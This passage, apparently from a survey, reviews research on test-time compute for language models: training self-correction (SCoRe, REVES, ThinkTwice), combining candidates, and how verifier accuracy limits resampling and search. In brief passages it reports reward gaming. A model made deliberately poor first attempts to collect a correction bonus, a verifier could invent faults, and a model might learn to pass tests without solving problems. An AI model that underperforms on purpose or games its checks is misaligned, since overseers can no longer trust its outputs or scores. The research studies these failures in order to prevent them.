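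Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate each BBEH subtask for how easily an answer can be checked. The rating correlated with the gain from revision (rank correlation 0.65). The researchers did not compare revision with sampling or voting, so the results do not show that revising an answer works better than generating a second one independently.

### Why imitating corrections fails

An obvious way to teach correction is to collect good examples and have the model imitate them, as Snell and colleagues did for their trained reviser. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this on Gemini 1.5 Flash before proposing their own method, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had the model answer many problems from the MATH benchmark and revise its answers, then built two kinds of training set. One, following a method called STaR, contained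 only the runs in which a wrong answer became right. The other paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stays right.

The results on 500 test problems, in per cent of all problems, were:

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
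| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful corrections learns that first answers are wrong, so it changes right ones too. Adding examples in which right answers are left unchanged fixes this, but with too many of them the model never changes anything.

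Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second cause, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to give its best answer immediately and then repeat it with little or no change.

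Reinforcement learning deals with the shift because the model practises on its own current mistakes, but it does not prevent the collapse. Rewarding only the second answer improved both answers together without widening the gap between them. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by improving a poor first answer or by giving a good one and repeating it. The reward does not favour improving the first answer, which is the strategy that would carry over to new problems.

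### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe changes the training so that repeating the first answer becomes less attractive:

1. In the first stage, the model earns reward for a correct second answer, and a penalty holds its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to make useful changes.
2. In the second stage, the model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

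The bonus is α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ score the first and second answers as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is therefore α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it spoils a right one, and 0 when correctness doesn't change. Removing the first stage cut the gain from the first answer to the second on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6.

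The bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. Two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more when α is above 1. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports this behaviour in a model that writes code to reproduce charts. The model began producing extremely poor first attempts when the researchers added a small bonus for self-correction. SCoRe shows little sign of this. Its first answers improved by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by 1.3 points, or two problems out of 164, on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

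Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improves self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from the model learning when to leave an answer alone. Training cut the share of correct answers that revision made wrong from 30% to 2%, and raised the share of wrong answers that revision fixed from just under 10% to 14.5%.

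How much revision adds to the final score depends on the task. On MATH, SCoRe's second answer is 11.8 points better than the original model's first, but 7.4 of those points were already present in SCoRe's first answer. A fairer comparison is with the model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher, using an extra call. On HumanEval, first answers did not improve, but revision raised the score from 52.4% to 64.6%, a net gain of 20 problems. The original model gained only 3 points from revising.

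The revisions also helped when combined with voting. Voting over 32 independent solutions to each MATH problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Dividing the 32 samples into 16 solutions and one revision of each raised it by 10.5 points.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

SCoRe needs problems with answers that a program can check. A proof has no final number to compare, and a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a model to judge proofs before training it to write better ones.

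Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier received more reward the closer its score came to theirs, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if the faults it reported did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the rated quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

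The proof writer had a familiar weakness. It could fix faults that the verifier pointed out, but when it had to judge its own proof it tended to call it correct, even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded the two together:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × quality of the analysis).

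A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and explains why, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the model earns up to 0.62 with an accurate rating and at most 0.50 with an inflated one. Only a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

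The trained model then revised its own proofs of problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, stopping when it gave itself full marks or reached eight attempts. Average proof quality rose substantially with the number of attempts allowed. When the model picked the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than average, so its scores were informative. The verifier that had supplied the training reward also graded the proofs in this experiment, so the result is less independent than it looks.

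Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. But it did far more than revise its own answers. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The same trained model wrote and checked every proof, without outside feedback while solving the problems.

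### Training on near misses

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REVES*, start from a problem with rewarding a whole chain of revisions. If a model answers wrong, wrong, then right, ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning gives all three answers the same credit, including the two mistakes. REVES turns the mistakes into exercises instead:

1. The current model revises each problem until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.
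2. The program keeps the chains that began with a wrong answer and ended with a right one.
3. Each answer in a kept chain becomes the basis for two new prompts, one asking the model to revise it and one asking whether it is correct.
4. The model trains on these prompts and the original problems, earning reward for one response at a time.
5. The improved model generates a new set of chains, because it no longer makes all the old mistakes.

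The comparison with plain reinforcement learning separates revision from first answers unusually well. These are the scores, in per cent, for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Benchmark | Training | One answer | Up to 32 attempts, outside signal to stop | Up to 4 attempts, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Plain | 17.9 | 33.5 | 18.7 |
| AIME 2024 | REVES | 14.9 | 45.7 | 19.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Plain | 10.4 | 22.9 | 12.5 |
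| AIME 2025 | REVES | 9.3 | 40.5 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | Plain | 76.1 | 85.9 | 78.6 |
| MATH-500 | REVES | 76.8 | 94.7 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Plain | 18.0 | 23.0 | – |
| LiveCodeBench | REVES | 18.9 | 29.5 | – |

The outside signal is the known answer on the maths problems and the public tests on LiveCodeBench, where the model also sees the test results. First answers are about level or slightly worse, so the large gains in the middle come from better later attempts. Most of the advantage disappears when the model has to decide when to stop from its own confidence, measured by how concentrated its token probabilities are near the end of a solution. On MATH-500, REVES then does worse than plain training. These results suggest that REVES improved the model's ability to find another answer far more than its ability to recognise a correct one.

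The training did somewhat improve the model's ability to recognize correct solutions. Given one right and one wrong solution to an AIME 2025 problem, the model was more confident in the right one 74.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% when the researchers left out the prompts about correctness.

On LiveCodeBench, the plainly trained model also scored lower by revising (23.0%) than by best-of-N (27.8%). With REVES training, the two methods were about level, at 29.5% and 29.3%.

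### Writing one answer from several candidates

A model can also revise several answers at once by sampling them in parallel, reading them all, and writing a new one. Unlike voting, this can produce a correct answer that none of the samples contains.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Refine* that small models gain little when they are only prompted, not trained, to write a new answer from several candidates. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 39.4% on five maths benchmarks when it did this with four candidates, the same as when it voted over them. Their method, Generative Self-Refinement, trains the small model to imitate a stronger teacher. In half of the 368,000 training examples, the teacher solves a problem directly. In the other half, it works from four of the small model's own attempts, including many sets in which all four are wrong.

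After training, single answers averaged 64.3%, voting over four answers reached 70.5%, and refinement, which writes a new answer from those four, reached 73.6%. Voting over five answers, which takes the same number of calls as refinement, reached 71.1%. So most of the improvement is in the first answers. On AIME 2024, first answers rose from 13.2% to 50.1%, and refinement then added 6 points over voting.

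A smaller experiment gives better evidence of a separate skill. The researchers trained three models on 20,000 examples each, with these results on AIME 2024, in per cent:

| Training examples | One answer | Answer from four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions only | 38.3 | 44.3 |
| Refinements only | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| Half of each | 37.5 | 51.5 |

The first and last models are almost equally good at answering in a single attempt, but the one trained to refine is 7 points better at using candidate answers. On AIME 2024, when only one of four candidates was right, the fully trained model succeeded 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. When all four were wrong, it found the right answer 5.9% of the time.

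Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, left the solver unchanged, so any gains could not come from better first answers. They took eight answers per problem from Qwen3-1.7B and used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy, AggLM, to combine them. On AIME 2025, single answers scored 35.7%, majority voting 45.9%, the untrained copy 44.9%, and AggLM 50.0%. At least one of the eight answers was right for 61.4% of problems, so AggLM still failed on many problems where it had been given a correct answer.

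AggLM's training set needed a balance of hard and easy problems. When it contained only problems on which the majority was wrong, the score fell to 46.1%, and when it also contained every easy problem, the score was 46.7%. A model trained only on problems where the majority is wrong isn't trained to recognize when the majority is right, much as a model trained only on successful corrections learns to treat every first answer as wrong.

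With candidates from the larger Qwen3-8B, AggLM reached 82.4% on AIME 2024, far above the 50.9% that its base model scores alone and slightly above the 81.6% from voting. This makes it unlikely that AggLM had simply become better at solving problems by itself.

### Holding the first answer fixed

A clean way to isolate revision is to give two models the same wrong answer. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) does this for agents that call software tools. Both agents started from the same 191 records, each ending in a failed call. The agent trained by reinforcement learning corrected 41.4% of the failures, and the untrained one corrected 27.2%. The trained agent can't have benefited from a better start, but both agents had feedback that the call had failed.

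*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which the model got no sign of whether the first answer was right. Training alternates between solving problems and revising one of the resulting solutions, with the same reward for a correct final answer in both steps. Each trained model then revised the solutions of every other model. The ThinkTwice model was the best reviser whichever model had written the solution, which is good evidence that revising is a separate skill from producing first answers. During training, its damage rate fell nearly to zero, while the rate for a model trained only to solve problems stayed more than five times as high.

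ThinkTwice's advantage over prompting is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. After ThinkTwice training, revision raised Qwen3-4B's coverage over four samples, averaged across five maths benchmarks, from 65.6% to 71.9%, a gain of 6.3 points. Before the training, revision raised it by 8.1 points, from 56.0% to 64.1%, though the model had more errors left to fix. Jiao and colleagues observe that some revisions complete promising solutions that the first attempt left unfinished. In those cases, revision helps partly by giving the model more room to write.

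### Whether the outside feedback is now in the weights

All of these training methods depend on feedback that the model did not have when it first answered. SCoRe, REVES and AggLM used known answers or software tests, and Generative Self-Refinement used a stronger teacher. DeepSeekMath-V2 used mathematicians' scores, and its proof writer began training from a copy of the verifier's weights. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this line of work and attributes its success to feedback on outcomes.

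Kambhampati and colleagues would call this compiling the verifier into the model, which is a fair description. It is compatible with the training view, which claims only that models can learn the skill. By the same standard, a model's ability to solve problems also comes from outside. But the description does rule out the stronger claim that models improved by reflecting on their own work without feedback on whether they were right.

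Training may also do less than it appears to. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a model that repairs faulty images. Early in reinforcement learning, a single repair attempt succeeded 23% of the time, but at least one of 16 attempts succeeded for 78% of the images. Later in training, these rates were 70% and 97%. Training mostly made the model reliable at repairs it could already produce occasionally. When a model lacks the underlying ability, training has little to make reliable. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning failed to produce self-correction in Korean in models that reasoned poorly in that language.

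To be useful in practice, the skill has to carry over to problems without an answer key, and there is some evidence that it does. A model trained with SCoRe on one set of programming problems also improved on another. A model trained with Generative Self-Refinement only on maths was tested on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Its refined answers beat voting by 7.2% in relative terms, while the untrained model's refined answers fell 7.6% short. However, both tests were close to the training data and used tasks with one definite answer.

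In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) set a harder test by changing the form of the second turn. They reimplemented SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, then challenged the models with other models' arguments for a different answer. SCoRe improved the models' first answers, but they gave up right answers under challenge about as often as before training. In the researchers' own method, the model argues against its own answer and then rules on that argument, and training rewards its answers and its ruling but not the opposing argument. Models trained this way gave up right answers less often than the other trained versions, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. That reward was also based on known answers. The models had learned the kind of revision they practised, and learning to review an answer on request did not teach them to defend it when challenged.

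## The view that the checker matters more than the order of attempts

On the third view, the gain from extra computation depends mainly on how well the final answer is chosen. Training can make a model better at revising, but each revision is only another candidate. Whether a model generates eight independent answers or revises one until there are eight versions, something has to pick which one to use.

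Snell and colleagues describe every method as a combination of a proposer, which generates candidates, and a verifier, which picks among them. Self-revision changes the proposer by adding the model's earlier attempts to its prompt. Best-of-N and beam search keep the same model and prompt and rely on the verifier. The Self-Refine loop also fits this description, though its rule of picking the last version is crude.

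### Accuracy as a product

As noted earlier, whenever the final answer has to be one of the candidates,

accuracy = coverage × conversion.

Conversion, a term from Yang and colleagues, is the chance of choosing a correct candidate when one exists.

Yang and colleagues measured coverage and conversion in October 2026 on five low-cost reasoning models. Each model wrote three candidate answers per task, then read all three and chose one. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote at least one correct answer for 38 of 60 maths problems (63% coverage) and chose a correct one for 30 of those 38 (79% conversion), so its overall accuracy was 50%. The same model solved 31 of the 60 when it answered only once.

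The researchers kept the candidates, so they could apply other selection rules to exactly the same programs. Programming contest problems come with a few public examples, which are sample inputs with the expected outputs. Over 100 problems and five models, the results were:

| Rule for choosing among the same three programs | Correct out of 500 | Change from answering once |
|---|---|---|
| The model names one | 376 | −8.6 points |
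| The same, but submit the first program if the model names none | 437 | +3.6 points |
| Submit the program that passes most public examples | 453 | +6.8 points |

Selecting with the public examples found a correct program in 99% of the 457 cases where at least one existed. Changing only the selection rule turned a clear loss into a clear gain. However, 61 of the 77 extra successes came from cases in which the model had returned no usable choice, which is a different fault from choosing a wrong program. The other 16 came from sets that mixed right and wrong programs.

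The identity alone doesn't establish the third view, because doubling coverage has the same effect in it as doubling conversion. The view also needs evidence that coverage is easier to raise than conversion.

### Rising coverage and flat accuracy

Brown and colleagues first provided that evidence in 2024, drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem. On 128 MATH problems, they measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried choosing an answer by majority voting, best-of-N with a trained reward model, and voting weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

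All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. This is unsurprising for voting, because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples does not change which answer is most common. The reward model's failure to improve further is stronger evidence for the third view, because a good scorer could pick out a correct solution even if it appeared only once.

Coverage grew steadily but slowly. Brown and colleagues could often fit it with the curve c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. To have a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, it needs 22 samples when p is 10% and about 2,300 when p is 0.1%. A benchmark contains both kinds of question, so each tenfold increase in samples lets the model solve some of the harder ones.

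When software could check the answers, higher coverage meant higher accuracy. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

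High coverage can be misleading on maths problems because it counts only final answers. A program that made 10,000 random guesses among the thousand possible answers to an AIME problem would have a 99.995% chance of guessing the correct one at least once. Brown and colleagues therefore read 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B reached the correct answer, and found sound reasoning in 96. For problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions. Lucky guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the high coverage on GSM8K. However, they did not repeat the check on MATH, where the coverage of a model with only 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57%.

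*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that the results differed at every number of samples. Solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning were more common on harder benchmarks. Some of the gap between coverage and accuracy in maths may therefore come from answers that no verifier should have accepted. Formal proofs don't have this weakness, because a proof checker tests every step.

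### What a perfect verifier is worth

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as samples increase, the accuracy of voting approaches a limit that depends only on how the model spreads its probability over answers. Weighting the votes by a reward model's scores raises this limit if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

The scores must beat chance by more on some questions than on others. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With many samples, the weighted vote picks the correct answer only if the correct answer's average score is more than 1.5 times the wrong answer's. A reward model that is slightly better than chance can therefore change the result only where the vote was already close.

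Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, calculated how many samples voting and best-of-N need. Their result depends on the gap

Δ = p(correct answer) − p(most likely wrong answer),

where p is the probability that the model gives an answer, added up over all the reasoning that could lead to it. They assume that Δ is positive, so the correct answer is also the most likely one. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, these numbers of samples are enough:

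- Voting: 2 log(1/δ) / Δ²
- Best-of-N: 2 log(1/δ) / Δ

They also show that these rates cannot be improved much in the worst case. For some models, voting with 1/Δ² samples or best-of-N with 1/Δ samples still fails with a probability that does not shrink as Δ gets smaller.

If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and the runner-up 20%, the gap Δ is 0.1. For a 95% chance of success, the formulas give about 600 samples for voting and 60 for best-of-N. With a gap of 0.02, they give about 15,000 for voting and 300 for best-of-N.

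The difference arises because voting has to separate two frequencies. After n samples, the correct answer leads by nΔ votes on average, but chance shifts the lead by roughly √n. The lead is reliable only when nΔ is well above √n, so n must be well above 1/Δ². Best-of-N needs the correct answer to appear just once. Each sample is correct with probability at least Δ, so the chance that the correct answer appears in n samples is at least 1 − (1 − Δ)^n.

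The formula is often far too pessimistic for best-of-N. In the 30% and 20% example, at least one of nine samples is correct 96% of the time. With a perfect verifier, success depends on how often the correct answer appears, regardless of how common the runner-up is.

The theorem assumes a perfect verifier, which scores the correct answer above every other. Huang, Li and colleagues say that this loses no generality, because when Δ is positive, p is such a score. But a user does not know p and would have to estimate it by sampling and counting answers, which is voting. The theorem is better read as comparing voting with a perfect checker. It also leaves out the case where a checker helps most, which is when the most likely answer is wrong. Voting then fails, but best-of-N with a perfect verifier still succeeds once the correct answer appears among the samples.

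Huang, Li and colleagues also prove a result about self-correction, but in their version the model sees a verifier's score for each earlier answer. Suppose there are K specialist models, and on the question at hand one of them comes within λ of the best possible score on average. They show that a single larger network can contain all K specialists, try them, read the scores and settle on a good one. The expected shortfall of its T-th answer is at most

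λ + reg(T),

where reg(T) is the remaining cost of not knowing which specialist is best. With a suitable learning rule it shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate. Independent samples cannot improve in this way, since the last comes from the same distribution as the first.

This is an advantage for sequential attempts, but it comes entirely from the scores. The proof also shows only that such a network exists for a simplified architecture, not that ordinary training would produce it.

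Their experiment also depends on the verifier. Small networks read a logic formula and a five-letter string, and had to copy the string if the formula could be true and reverse it otherwise. Accuracy stalled at 63% without verifier signals, but with them the larger networks came close to 100%. However, there were only two candidate outputs, so rejecting one reveals the answer. Stechly and colleagues had made the same point about multiple-choice questions.

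### What a faulty verifier does to resampling

Most verifiers make mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because it ends the search, while after a rejection the program can draw another sample. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions known to be correct. Such errors waste attempts but do not put a wrong program into use.

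Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such false positives cap accuracy however many samples a user can afford. Let r be the chance that a sample is correct, c the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and s the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

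rc / (rc + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

The number of samples does not appear in the formula.

In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder HumanEval tasks, r was 0.13, and the tests accepted every correct program and rejected 75% of wrong ones. At these rates, 130 of every 1,000 programs are correct and pass. The other 870 are wrong, but about 218 of them also pass. Only 37% of the programs that pass are therefore correct, and drawing a million programs would not change that share.

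Better tests would raise the cap substantially. If they rejected 95% of wrong programs, 75% of accepted programs would be correct. Doubling the model's success rate to 0.26 with the original tests would raise that share to only 58%.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes later attempts worse than earlier ones. In the same example, 58% of tasks are easy, and on those 87% of programs are correct. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one:

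| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is not worthwhile, even if computation is free. In experiments with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Under that assumption, the best limit for every model was five attempts or fewer.

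To find the false positives, they used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test sets to decide which programs were correct. One task asked for only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Tasks with poor tests like these accounted for most of the effect.

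The weaker models produced more false positives under the same tests. For several of them, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no amount of sampling could have matched its accuracy. These models are now old and the tests were unusually limited, but the formula applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Best-of-N with a scoring model has a related problem, because it returns the highest-scoring answer in the pool. Suppose a model is correct 40% of the time, 1% of its answers contain a mistake that the scorer rates above any correct answer, and its other mistakes all score low. Best-of-N then succeeds about 90% of the time with 10 samples, 37% with 100 and 2% with 400. This kind of error would cause a decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples, though theirs was much milder.

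One remedy is to favour high-scoring answers that also resemble the other sampled answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends this form of best-of-N when the reward model is only a rough guide to quality.

### How the best method changes with difficulty

Experiments by Snell and colleagues show how proposers and verifiers interact. They used 500 MATH problems and PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023. To measure difficulty, they drew 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share of answers that were correct. These groups predicted which method would work more accurately than human difficulty ratings did. Because users have no answer key, the researchers also tried sorting the questions by the verifier's average score.

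They trained their process reward model without human labels. From each step of a solution, the base model generated several continuations, and the share that reached the correct answer became the training target for that step. The reward model's score therefore estimates how likely that base model is to reach the correct answer from a given step.

With few samples, beam search guided by these scores beat best-of-N. With many, it fell behind. Sorting the questions by difficulty explains the reversal:

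- On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest group, neither made meaningful progress.

On easy questions, the base model often succeeds without guidance and the verifier is mostly right. Snell and colleagues suggest that searching harder then mainly amplifies the verifier's few errors, as in the repetitive and very short solutions described earlier. On harder questions, correct solutions are rare, so steering the model towards one is worth the risk of verifier errors. They also tried lookahead search, which generates a few more steps before scoring each option. It generally did worse than the other methods with the same compute, because generating the extra steps used up samples.

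The revision experiments used a model trained on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, drawn from 64 independent answers to each question. Its answers gradually improved over a chain of revisions, even when the chain was longer than any in training. But it had never seen a correct answer in its prompt during training, and it changed about 38% of correct answers to wrong ones.

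They dealt with this by choosing an answer from the whole chain, by vote or with a verifier, instead of returning the last version. This strongly supports the third view, because a revision that makes a correct answer wrong does no harm if the correct version is still among the candidates and the verifier can pick it out. Much of the effort in SCoRe to teach a model when to leave an answer alone could, in principle, go into building a better selector.

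The order of attempts also mattered, however, since a chain of revisions beat the same number of independent samples when both used the same selector. With 128 answers per question, the model did best on easy questions when it used all of them for revisions, and on harder questions when it ran several chains of revisions in parallel. Snell and colleagues interpret revision as a local search around an approach that is roughly right, and parallel sampling as a search across different approaches.

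Choosing the best method for each difficulty group saved up to three quarters of the samples. With revisions, 64 samples used this way outperformed 256 in ordinary best-of-N. When the choice was between beam search and best-of-N, 16 samples did nearly as well as 64. The paper is best known for this fourfold saving, but the figure leaves out the 2,048 samples needed to measure difficulty, which is eight times the 256-sample budget. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission, and the saving is real only for someone who can estimate difficulty with little compute.

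They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation, including training. Extra samples from the small model usually worked better on easy and medium questions, or when the model would answer relatively few questions in total. The larger model was better on the hardest questions.

### Beam search on newer models

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compared several reward models under the same beam search. Its own reward model estimates the probability of reaching the correct answer from the current partial solution, so scores from different solutions are comparable. On two maths benchmarks, this reward model gave the highest accuracy for both Qwen2.5-Math models and, in most cases, for Llama 3.1 8B, none of which are reasoning models.

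Beam search has given discouraging results on reasoning models when the model's own probabilities served as the scorer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports tests of eight open models on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The search kept the partial solutions to which the model gave the highest probability, with no separate reward model. Once it kept more than two, accuracy dropped sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and stayed level or fell for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. These results are evidence against likelihood as a checker, but they don't show how beam search with a good process reward model would perform on the same models.

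He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, explain mathematically how likelihood can fail. They study a beam search that estimates the probability of each next token from N samples and uses a reward model only on finished answers. Let C be 1 divided by the probability of the correct next token, so C is 50 if the model draws it 2% of the time. They construct a case in which ordinary beam search loses the correct path at least half the time whenever N is no more than C²/16, which is 156 for C = 50. Unlikely tokens that appear in the sample displace the correct path from the beam.

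The remedy discards any token whose share of the samples is below a threshold, which makes the number of samples needed grow roughly in proportion to C instead of C². On long answers, this version has better guarantees than best-of-N. If the correct token has a probability of one half at each of 20 steps, an independent sample gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts, while beam search only has to find a one-in-two token at each step. The difference is smaller in practice because the analysis allows only one correct response, and most maths problems have many acceptable solutions.

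The guarantee also requires the correct path to be more probable than every other path at every length, by a margin that grows with length. He and colleagues prove that without this condition, a search that keeps one path can lose the correct one at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The condition amounts to assuming that the model's own probabilities are already a good checker.

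More elaborate searches may need an even more accurate scorer. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches and passes the results back to earlier steps, suits complex problems only if the reward model is at least 90% accurate.

### Where the proposals still matter

A better checker cannot help when none of the attempts is correct. This was the case for Snell and colleagues' hardest group and for the Pythia family of small models, which Brown and colleagues tested on contest programming. No Pythia model solved any of the problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Only a better proposer can raise accuracy on such tasks, through a stronger model, more training or useful feedback between attempts.

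The two factors in the identity are also not fully independent. The same unit tests were a better verifier for GPT-4o than for weaker models, because the weaker models wrote more of the faulty programs that the tests missed. A checker's error rate therefore has to be measured on the candidates it will judge, and it can change when the proposer changes. If a model that revises with the verifier's feedback learns to pass the tests without solving the problem, conversion could fall even as more candidates pass.

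The identity applies only to methods that return one of the candidates. Generative Self-Refinement and AggLM write a new answer after reading several candidates, so coverage is not a strict upper bound on their accuracy.

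## Whether a model can recognise its own errors

A model that revises its own work must act as its own verifier. It has to detect that an answer is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it, and the answer stays wrong if any step fails. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of self-correction to detection, arguing that models cannot judge their own reasoning. Researchers who regard correction as a trainable skill reply that models often have the ability but do not habitually use it. The cause matters less to researchers who focus on the verifier, because a better verifier can judge the answers in the model's place.

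### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors separately from repairing them. They had PaLM 2 write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. On four of the five, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed with one another almost perfectly. Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct.

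When the models reasoned about every step in turn, they found fault with many more error-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra call to the model is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there. If each step had a 5% chance of a false alarm, for example, an error-free solution of twelve steps would fail the check 46% of the time.

To test repair, they gave PaLM 2 the marked location. The program cut the solution off just before the faulty step, sampled a different version of that step, and let the model continue from there. For comparison, they did the same from a random step. The results, in per cent, were:

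| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random step | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

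Providing the true location of the error raised the repair rate on every task, but the paper's title overstates the result, because PaLM 2 still left more than half of its wrong answers unrepaired. The model also rewrote its answers without access to the faulty step, so the method is closer to drawing a new sample from a good starting point than to criticising a mistake. The figures for correct answers that revision made wrong come from only 45 solutions on most tasks.

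In simulations, locating errors with 60% to 70% accuracy was enough for revision to fix more answers than it broke on most tasks. GPT-4 and a small classifier trained for the purpose both fell short of that accuracy. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the first error in a maths solution even when given the reference solution, so the difficulty can't just be that they don't know the right answer.

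### The accuracy-correction paradox

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, from January 2026, measures the abilities on models' own mistakes. Three models answered 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and each then faced only the solutions it had got wrong:

| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
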